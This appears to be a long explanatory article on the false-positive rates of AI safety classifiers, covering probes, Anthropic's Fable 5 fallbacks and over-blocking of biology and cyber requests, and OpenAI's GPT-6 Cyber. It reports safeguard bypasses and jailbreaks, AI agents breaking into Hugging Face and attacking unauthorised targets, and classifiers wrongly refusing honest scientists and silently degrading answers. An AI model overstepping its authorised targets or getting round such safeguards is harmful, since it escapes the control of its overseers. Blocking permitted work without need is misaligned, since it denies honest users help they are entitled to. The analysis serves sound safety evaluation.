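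In a sample of 5,000 conversations, 0.38% is 19. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6% through chance alone. For a service with ten million conversations a day, that range is about 20,000 to 60,000 extra refusals daily.

The rate of wrongful refusals also depends on which subjects the rules cover. When the researchers applied the same improved method to the rules for all four kinds of weapon, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the rate under the narrower rules. Every forbidden topic is close to some harmless ones, so forbidding more topics puts more ordinary questions near the threshold. Even under the narrower rules, the classifiers wrongly refused questions about chemistry more often than average.

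### A cheap first stage and a stronger second one

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This helps because an answer that looks harmless by itself can be harmful as a reply to a particular question. The change also made the system use 50% more compute.

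Next the researchers added a smaller classifier that reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to the stronger classifier, which makes the decision. A false positive in the first stage uses some extra computation, but no user notices it, so the researchers could set that threshold low enough to pass on about 10% of traffic. Together with other savings, this cut computation to 28% of the previous generation's. The first stage used about three quarters of that 28% because it still had to read everything.

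In the last step they replaced the first stage with a linear probe. Each layer of a language model produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up, as IBM's neural network for boot sectors did with its three-byte sequences. It needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

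A single odd word can raise a probe's score enough to stop an answer. The researchers therefore averaged the score over 16 tokens in training, and chose a training method that penalizes confident mistakes anywhere in a harmless exchange. In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). The second test is useful because the probe and the classifier agreed with each other less closely than two ordinary classifiers did.

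Google has built probes for its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) confirms that probes take little compute, but finds that those trained on short texts failed on long ones, which are common in real use. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### What the successor achieved

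Anthropic ran the finished system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, meaning that the system judged real traffic but its verdicts had no effect. The probe passed 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

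| System | Cost, previous generation = 100 | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages, no probe | 28 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Most of the nearly eightfold fall in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, came before the new design, since the previous generation, as rebuilt for this comparison, already refused only 0.073%. That earlier fall probably came in large part from the thresholds, which the researchers had set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Adding the probe raised the refusal rate slightly, from 0.036% to 0.05%. The ICLR conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the lower rate for its "production-grade" system, which had no probe. The clearest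 gain is in compute. If the previous generation added the 23.7% reported in 2025, the new system adds less than 1%.

The red-teaming results are encouraging but rest on very few successes. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody got the final system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, and only one attack counted as high-risk. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce 3.7 such attacks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final system may well be the hardest to break, but there are too few successes to be sure. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Outside the bounty programme, experts using automated tools and a lot of effort found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe.

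### Why a refusal rate is not a false-positive rate

A refusal rate is the share of all exchanges that the system blocks, rightly or wrongly. In terms of the base rate, detection rate and false-positive rate, it is

πt + (1−π)f.

The first term is the correct refusals. If one exchange in a million is dangerous, they make up at most 0.0001 of the 0.05 percentage points, and the false-positive rate is almost equal to the refusal rate. If instead one exchange in 2,500 breaks the rules and the classifier catches 90% of those, correct refusals account for 0.036 points and the false-positive rate is about 0.014%. Somebody has to read a sample of the blocked exchanges to find out which case is closer to the truth.

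When violations are rare, the refusal rate is an upper limit for the false-positive rate. Anthropic treats the two rates as the same when it describes the 0.38% as refusals of harmless queries, although the sample came from all traffic. This description is probably nearly right, since few users ask about chemical weapons.

A trickier problem is that the two rates use different units. Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define their rate as the share of queries refused. If a conversation contains eight queries, and each independently has a 0.05% chance of being refused, about 0.4% of conversations will contain at least one refusal. That is slightly more than Sharma and colleagues' figure, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

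### 5,000 harmless exchanges for nine dangerous ones

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, ten of them dangerous. Its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. The 0.05% rate matches Anthropic's refusal rate, and the other numbers are assumed.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges a day | 10 | 9,999,990 |
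| Blocked | 9 | about 5,000 |
| Allowed | 1 | about 9,995,000 |

Of 5,009 blocks, 9 are correct, a precision of 0.18%, even though a block multiplies the odds of danger by 1,800. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be more than 500 times lower, at about 0.00009%.

This falls far short of Axelsson's standard. If people had to check every block, at five minutes each, one day's blocks would take 417 hours, a full day's work for 52 people. They would find one dangerous exchange for every 556 false alarms.

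But nobody has to review a block, so the only losses are those of the 5,000 users wrongly refused, and the cost rule from intrusion detection applies directly. Blocking is worthwhile if letting a dangerous exchange through is at least 556 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If each wrongful refusal costs the user a dollar's worth of time and annoyance, the total is $5,000 a day, or about $556 for each dangerous answer withheld. That seems reasonable for instructions that bring somebody materially closer to a weapon of mass destruction, but it would be absurd for instructions on picking a lock.

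The same reasoning explains the first stage of Anthropic's system. If it passed on 5.5% of this traffic, it would escalate 550,000 exchanges a day to find ten, a precision of at best one in 55,000. That is acceptable because each escalation uses only a fraction of a second of computing. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) make a similar point about video calls with impostors in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*. An extra identity check may be acceptable in one setting and too disruptive in another, so they want evaluators to state the base rate and decide in advance which interruptions count as unnecessary.

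The trade-off may be worse than it looks, for two reasons. The first is that a block may not prevent anything. Someone who gets a refusal can try again, and if each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of seven will succeed about half the time. Sharma and colleagues respond that making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs good answers to nearly all of them. In an illustrative model, they give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful red-teamer, so the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and an attacker who can keep retrying a failed step will do better.

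The other is that false blocks don't fall evenly. If 1% of the harmless exchanges concern chemistry and biology, and all the false blocks fall on them, one in twenty of those exchanges gets a refusal. A toxicologist would find the product close to useless while the average user never noticed the classifier. (For Claude Fable 5, in 2026, Anthropic nevertheless chose to block some requests that were probably harmless.)

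If the service closed accounts instead of blocking single exchanges, it would punish about 5,000 innocent people a day to catch nine others.

### A hundred checks in one session

A person who asks one question a day would wait years for a false block at a rate of 0.05%. A program that uses a language model as an agent, to write software for example, may send it hundreds of requests in an afternoon. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n checks is

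1 − (1−f)ⁿ.

| Checks in the session | f = 0.5% | f = 0.05% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 39% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% | 9.5% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a session of 100 checks has about a 5% chance of a false block. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a rate of 0.01%. A block in the middle of a long task can do more damage than one at the start of a chat, because it may hold up all the work that depends on the answer.

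Errors within a session are unlikely to be independent, since the requests are usually about the same thing. Suppose that one session in 100 concerns a sensitive but harmless subject, and that the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of requests on that subject and none on any other. The average false-positive rate is still 0.05%. But almost every session on that subject runs into a block within 100 checks, and no other session does, so about 1% of all sessions have a false block, instead of the 5% expected if errors were independent. The total number of false blocks is the same in both cases, but clustering concentrates them on fewer people, who are each blocked more often.

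Repeated checks also catch more attacks. If an attacker's session contains five dangerous exchanges and the classifier has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one 97% of the time. Both the detection rate and the false-positive rate are higher per session than per exchange, as both are when an operator responds to an alarm from either of two detectors instead of relying on one.

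### Classifiers that reason first

Asking a model to think before it answers usually makes it more accurate, so developers have tried this with safety classifiers. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested whether it still helps when false positives have to be rare. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to judge whether requests and answers were safe, and ran it on nine safety test sets, both with and without having it write out its reasoning before the verdict.

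Reasoning increased the share of correct verdicts but reduced detection when false positives were limited to 1%. With its default threshold, the reasoning classifier caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts and flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold until the classifier flagged no more than 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of the unsafe ones. Without reasoning, it caught 40.0% at the same limit.

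Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning causes the problem by pushing nearly all of the classifier's scores close to 0 or 1. In one example, a harmless message started with a 9% probability of being unsafe and reached 99% by the end of the reasoning. Correct detections have similar scores, so no threshold can remove such a mistake and keep them. Without reasoning, the classifier's mistakes tended to have middling scores, so a higher threshold removed many of them. On two of the nine test sets, the reasoning classifier caught 89% and 97% of unsafe text at the default threshold but none at the 1% limit.

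Averaging the scores from both modes recovered much of what each did well. Even so, a 1% limit on false positives is generous, because in the example above it would mean blocking 100,000 harmless exchanges every day.

### Seven guard models on real Polish prompts

Researchers rarely publish a classifier's precision on ordinary traffic. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reports it for seven models, tested on 3,000 randomly sampled prompts from Polish speakers' conversations with language models. Two people judged each prompt that any of the models flagged, and a third settled disagreements. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

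| Model | Prompts flagged | Rightly | Wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, version 1.1 | 85 | 66 | 19 | 77.7% |
| Bielik Guard 0.5B, version 1.1 | 89 | 67 | 22 | 75.3% |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, version 1.0 | 110 | 74 | 36 | 67.3% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 31.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 13.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 7.8% |

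Precision ranged from 7.8% to 77.7%, and false positives account for nearly all of the difference. The best model and Qwen3Guard each correctly flagged 66 prompts, but Qwen3Guard had 27 times as many false positives. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the annotators judged each model by its own definition of unsafe, and some definitions are broader than others. The annotators also didn't read the prompts that no model flagged, so nobody knows how many unsafe prompts all seven models missed. The researchers who ran the test also developed the best model.

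Bielik Guard's precision of 77.7% is far higher than any in the weapons example, mainly because the base rate is higher. The model screens for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and at least 2.2% of the prompts contained at least one of these. Its false-positive rate of 0.63% is more than ten times Anthropic's refusal rate. If only one prompt in 10,000 were unsafe and the model caught 90% of unsafe prompts, its precision would be 1.4%.

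### Why test scores mislead

Bielik Guard also shows that a test set can be a very poor predictor of precision. Version 1.0 flagged too many prompts as crime, so the developers corrected the threshold for that category. They tested both the original and the corrected version on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 toxic prompts, 97% of which concern crime.

| Bielik Guard 0.1B | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
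| Detection rate, Gadzi Język | 70.2% | 55.7% |
| Precision, Gadzi Język | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| Precision, real prompts | 67.3% | 77.7% |
| Wrongly flagged real prompts, of 3,000 | 36 | 19 |

The correction nearly halves the false positives on real prompts. This benefit doesn't appear on the test set, which contains almost nothing harmless to flag. There the correction looks like a mistake, because it lowers detection by 14 points and raises precision by less than one point.

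Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), who built a competing Polish classifier, calculated in *Baszta* how well a useless classifier would score on the same data. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into a number between 0 and 1. A classifier that labels every prompt as crime, and assigns no other category, scores 0.910 with the categories pooled. They also found that thresholds fitted to this data flag every safe text as crime, so they refitted them on data that included safe text, which lowered the detection rate somewhat.

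Most test sets are less lopsided, with about as many harmful items as harmless ones, but that is still far from the mix in real traffic. At its default threshold, the reasoning classifier in the Apple study would have a precision of 83% on an evenly divided set, but only 0.5% if one message in 1,000 were unsafe.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, reported the precision of a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. On English test sets with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, precision was between 96% and 100%, depending on the category. He calculated that if 1% of messages were harmful, the lower limits on precision would be 8% to 20%. These limits are deliberately pessimistic. In three of the six categories the service made no false positives, but each category had fewer than 120 harmless messages, so the true false-positive rate could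 still be 3%. For social engineering, where the service flagged 4.3% of harmless messages, the measured rates give a precision of about 18% if 1% of messages are harmful. A software company commissioned the study. All of the messages are synthetic, and the harmless ones were written to be hard to classify, so the service might make fewer errors on ordinary messages.

The low precision in these cases is calculated from assumed base rates. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a direct measurement from outside computer security. One detector had a precision of 100% on data where every item was a true case, 91% where 82% were, and 18% where 10.5% were. The average of the first two results is about 95%, far above the third. The formula for precision, using the detector's false-positive rate and the third base rate, predicted 17.7%.

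A developer can avoid all of these mistakes by setting the threshold on real traffic, but the setting may not last. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model with an updated one. A probe reads the model's activations, so an update can shift every score for the same prompts. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, and fell by at least half in one. The area under the ROC curve, which most developers would check, never changed by more than 0.006, because harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones and only the threshold was wrong. In all nine comparisons in the first part of the study, running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold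 brought the rate back to about 1%.

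## Claude Fable 5 and deliberate over-blocking in 2026

When Anthropic's researchers set the thresholds of their first Constitutional Classifiers, they capped the number of harmless requests the classifiers could block and accepted whatever level of detection that allowed. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic instead decided which kinds of help must not reach the public and accepted a large number of false positives to make sure they didn't.

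Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Safety classifiers check every request to Fable 5. If one flags a request about biology or cybersecurity, the system sends the request to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal would, because the weaker model often gives a good enough answer.

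Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the biology safeguards were so strict. The company's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help unavailable elsewhere. Dangerous and beneficial work can also look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate such cases, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It wrote that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

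In cybersecurity, Anthropic blocked less, but it still blocked requests that it did not consider dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers are designed to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger than for any earlier model. The next table summarises Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity requests. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a penetration test is an attack on a system with its owner's permission.

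| Category | Examples | Intended treatment at Fable 5's return in July |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, data theft, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
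| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

### Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". It also said that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats the figure. The figure counts every session with at least one fallback, whether right or wrong, so it is not a false-positive rate or a share of requests. If each session contained 20 requests and fallbacks were independent of each other, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of requests, roughly five times the refusal rate Anthropic had measured for its weapons classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

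Fallbacks were certainly not independent, since nearly every biology question led to one. If 3% of sessions were about biology and all of those fell back, the total fallback rate could stay below 5% while biologists hardly ever got an answer from Fable 5.

Within hours, researchers, developers and security specialists were reporting large numbers of false positives, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger the safeguards. These reports are consistent with the 5% figure, although the outlet presents them as contradicting it. An immunologist is just the kind of user who would encounter fallbacks unusually often, and people whose sessions went smoothly had no reason to post about it.

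Some observers suspected that the system judged the conversation history and the user's profile as well as the latest message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* confirms part of this. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so something the user never typed can cause a fallback. After a fallback, even one caused by a false positive, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation.

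One safeguard drew particular anger because it was invisible. When a request concerned the development of advanced AI systems, such as the design of specialised chips, Fable 5 gave a worse answer without telling the user. In response, Anthropic made these interventions visible too. Visibility matters for fairness and for measuring errors, since users can't report a false positive they don't know about, and a researcher testing the model would mistake the worse answer for a lack of ability.

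### The suspension and the stricter classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put both models under export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the country. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. If the suspension is treated as a detector of foreign nationals, its detection rate and false-positive rate were both 100%, because it blocked every user.

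The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had got into the safety margin but had not reached the abilities the margin protects.

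The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how many more. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

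Antivirus vendors made a similar trade-off when they loosened a heuristic to catch a new virus. In the toy example from the 1990s, the threshold that caught virus C also flagged a disk-repair tool, because the tool did some of the same things. Amazon's researchers had obtained what Anthropic called routine defensive work, which ordinary debugging closely resembles. A vendor could often avoid the problem by adding a signature for the one virus, with almost no extra false alarms. This is harder with plain-language requests, because people can reword them endlessly. A classifier has to recognise the kind of request, so it will also catch some harmless requests that resemble it.

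The 99% figure is a detection rate for a technique that the developers already knew and had trained against, so it is weak evidence about the next bypass. At exactly 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. Anthropic replied that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the new classifier prevented little harm directly, since several less capable models could already give the same help. It can still be defended on the grounds that a variation on a bypass that reaches only the safety margin now might reach something dangerous later, so blocking the bypass early preserves the margin. But the classifier also interrupts honest programmers more often, and without knowing the size of that increase, nobody outside the company can judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

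### The August update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules to describe permitted uses in detail, with feedback from internal and external experts, then used them to produce new training data and retrain the classifier. Anthropic reported that the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85% in its testing. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5.

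An 85% reduction would leave about 15 of every 100 biology fallbacks seen at launch. If people ask the same questions as before, and the new classifier still catches everything the new rules restrict, then at most about 15 of the original 100 requests were restricted. The launch classifier's precision was therefore no more than about 15%, even counting every dual-use request as correctly blocked.

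That calculation assumes that the new classifier misses nothing. A large fall in fallbacks can come from a better classifier or from a higher threshold, and switching the classifier off would have eliminated them entirely. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gave no detection rate for either the old or the new version. No outside group seems to have published one either. The method is a credible way to improve the classifier itself, because more detailed lists of permitted topics had helped Anthropic cut wrongful refusals in 2025. But the new boundary is closer to the dangerous requests, which leaves less room for error.

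Anthropic described the same update slightly differently when it released Fable 5.1 in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the 85% reduction to benign requests on elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August figure covered all biology fallbacks. Both can be about right only if hardly any of the original fallbacks were for dual-use requests. If 10 of every 100 fallbacks had been for dual-use requests and all 10 still fell back, an 85% cut in the other 90 would leave 23 or 24 fallbacks in total, a reduction of about 76%.

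Fable 5.1 also came with looser cybersecurity safeguards. The announcement's summary claims 60% fewer false positives, but the details refer to about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and interventions include correct blocks. Part of the drop also came from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 often was not. If, for illustration, 40 of every 100 interventions had concerned vulnerability finding, permitting it would remove those 40, and the classifier would need to avoid only 20 of the remaining 60 to reach the advertised figure.

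Anthropic commissioned tests of the cyber safeguards from two outside organisations, and automated testing from the security company Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a critical bypass. Such tests measure how well a classifier resists people trying to defeat it, not how many harmful biology requests it misses after the August change.

### When the person blocked is an honest scientist

When a virologist with a legitimate project asks Fable 5 about growing a pathogen, the classifier sends her request to Opus. This is a false positive if the classifier is meant to detect people who intend harm, but not if it is meant to detect dual-use content.

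The choice makes an enormous difference to the error rates. Take 100,000 requests, with invented numbers:

| Who sends the request | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 10 | 9 |
| Honest professionals, dual-use content | 990 | 900 |
| Everyone else, ordinary content | 99,000 | 495 |

The same 1,404 blocks can then look like the work of a fairly good detector or a terrible one.

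| | Target is restricted content | Target is malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Detection rate | 91% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Precision | 65% | 0.6% |

Anthropic mostly uses the content of a request to decide whether blocking it counts as a false positive. It calls a block on debugging or on a question about symptoms a false positive, but it intends to block penetration testers. Anthropic acknowledges that whether penetration testing is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. The text of a request usually can't establish either, and Helman and Liepins's 1993 result applies: if honest and malicious users send the same requests, no detector can tell them apart.

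The content-based rate measures how well the classifier follows its rules, so it is the right one for engineers trying to improve the classifier. Judging the policy requires the intent-based rate, which measures how the rules affect honest people. When Anthropic announces fewer false positives, it mainly means the content-based kind, so a virologist may notice no improvement.

The definition also affects what customers pay. Anthropic says it charges for a request blocked before any answer appears if the biology classifier flagged it, but not if the cybersecurity classifier did. The charge is meant to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and Anthropic says biology is one of the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest. The virologist pays for both her blocked request and the answer from Opus, because Anthropic counts the block as correct.

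### Whether a possible catastrophe justifies blocking a field

Anthropic justified the launch settings by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Under the cost rule from intrusion detection, that argument can justify blocking almost any biology question. If one helpful answer to a malicious user raised the chance of a biological attack by 1 in 10,000, and the attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected cost of the answer would be $100 million. If a needless fallback cost an honest user $1, blocking would be worthwhile whenever the probability that a request is malicious exceeded about 1 in 100 million, and hardly any biology question could be shown to fall below that threshold.

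The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows these numbers, and the result depends heavily on them. A big enough catastrophe would justify blocking nearly anything. But if answering a malicious request raises the chance of an attack by only 1 in 10 million, the expected cost is $100,000. If fallbacks also delay medical research, so that the average one costs $100, blocking makes sense only for requests with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious, and most biology questions should go through.

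The chance of an attack has to be compared with what the attacker could do without Fable 5. Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses, published in July, does this by giving the lowest rating to any bypass that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, whatever the output looks like. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found it before anyone else would have been dangerous, but every scanner now detects it. By that standard, the finding that led to the June suspension would probably get the lowest rating too, although Anthropic drafted the scale afterwards and had an obvious interest in the outcome.

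Defenders make the same point about attackers' alternatives. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel at a disadvantage under OpenAI's restrictions. Attackers can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run and modify, and remove its guardrails. Restrictions on the leading models mostly slow down honest people if open-weight models are nearly as good, but deny attackers something valuable if open-weight models are much weaker. The objection is therefore strongest for routine tasks that many models can do and weakest for abilities that only the newest models have.

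Blocking defenders also leaves software unrepaired. Anthropic recognized this when it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities. It had argued in July that defenders gain more than attackers from learning what to fix. A software company can send out a patch within days, but biology has no equally quick remedy, because a new vaccine takes much longer.

How much honest users lose depends on the gap between Fable and the model that replaces it. On a test of scientific research tasks in Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 24.7%, about the same given the margin of error, so a scientist sent to Opus 5 in August may not have lost much. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, so the same fallback cost considerably more a month later. (Anthropic ran Fable with its safeguards on, which probably lowered its scores.)

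Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. On one programming test, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. The five-point loss is noticeable but tolerable. However, it is an average over all the tasks in the test, and someone who works only on exploit development would lose far more.

The case for broad blocking also depends on the alternative. Releasing Fable 5 with the block made nobody worse off than not releasing it at all, since biologists had no access either way and everyone else got the model sooner. But biologists gained nothing from the early release compared with waiting a few weeks for a better classifier. The near-total block was in force for only about 40 days of service, excluding the suspension, which makes it easier to defend as a stopgap. For professional biologists, the restrictions did not end in August. Anthropic's *Expanding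 support for scientists* confirmed later that month that these biologists would still be limited to Opus models.

### Verified access

If a developer can't tell from the text of a request who is asking, it can find out separately. Anthropic runs two programmes that give vetted people more permissive safeguards: the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists.

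Their effect on the detector is like that of an antivirus vendor's list of known clean files. In the invented example above, 990 honest and 10 malicious requests had dual-use content, so 1% of dual-use requests were malicious. If the professionals who send 90% of the honest ones get verified and move to the other model, 99 honest requests remain, along with the same 10 malicious ones.

| | Before verification | After verification |
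|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of dual-use requests | 1% | 9.2% |
| Honest dual-use requests blocked | 900 | 90 |
| Malicious requests blocked | 9 | 9 |
| Ordinary requests blocked | 495 | 495 |
| Precision, all blocks | 0.6% | 1.5% |

The base rate among the remaining dual-use requests rises ninefold, and 90% of the wrongly blocked professionals get their answers. Overall precision barely improves, because the classifier still blocks 495 ordinary requests. Verification doesn't help the people who sent those requests, who need a better classifier. If the classifier also blocked 85% fewer ordinary requests, as in the August update, precision would rise to about 5%. The two measures together do much more than either alone, though about 19 in 20 blocks would still affect harmless users.

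Malicious requests should be rarer among verified users than in the general population, so a looser threshold is appropriate for those users. But a malicious person who gets verified, or who steals a verified account, can do more damage under the looser threshold. Malware authors stole software-signing certificates to exploit the same kind of trust.

Vetting is also a detector with its own base rate. Suppose 10,000 people apply, five of whom mean harm, and the vetting rejects four of the five and 10% of the honest applicants. It turns away about 1,000 honest people to stop four. This is more manageable than the same error rate on requests, because each person needs vetting only once and staff can ask for more evidence. The honest people who are rejected, or who never qualify to apply, remain in the general pool and may include students, independent researchers and scientists in countries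 the programme does not cover. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

### OpenAI's restrictions, and both companies by November

OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the company paused the model for triggering its safety protocols, then released it about a month later, in September. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The model refuses some cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for vetted users has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for offensive-style work such as penetration testing.

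On 5 November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, initially only for selected Daybreak Red customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes this restriction to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla rated as highly severe. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. These results support both sides of the argument about access, since finding such flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them.

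The conditions for access to GPT-6 Cyber address stolen accounts as well as dishonest applicants. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* lists these conditions, citing OpenAI's safety documentation. Companies must prove their identity, describe their intended use, and restrict the model to managed devices. Individual researchers need an invitation, an identity check and a physical security key. The magazine reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber complied with all general security tasks, 96% of exploit-development tasks and 97% of penetration-testing exercises. If all of these tasks were legitimate, the false-positive rate was 4% for exploit development and 3% for penetration testing, the work for which verified customers most need the model.

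Verifying the customer doesn't guarantee that the model behaves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets the researcher has authorised. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that in a test with tempting targets nearby, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. OpenAI observed no violations when the model was given additional safety instructions.

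OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers in the following weeks, and it offered Astra to more organisations and individual researchers through Daybreak Blue. It said it was also seeing more attempts at misuse. If misuse is growing faster than ordinary use, the base rate is rising, and an unchanged classifier will become more precise. OpenAI gave no rate, so it is impossible to say by how much.

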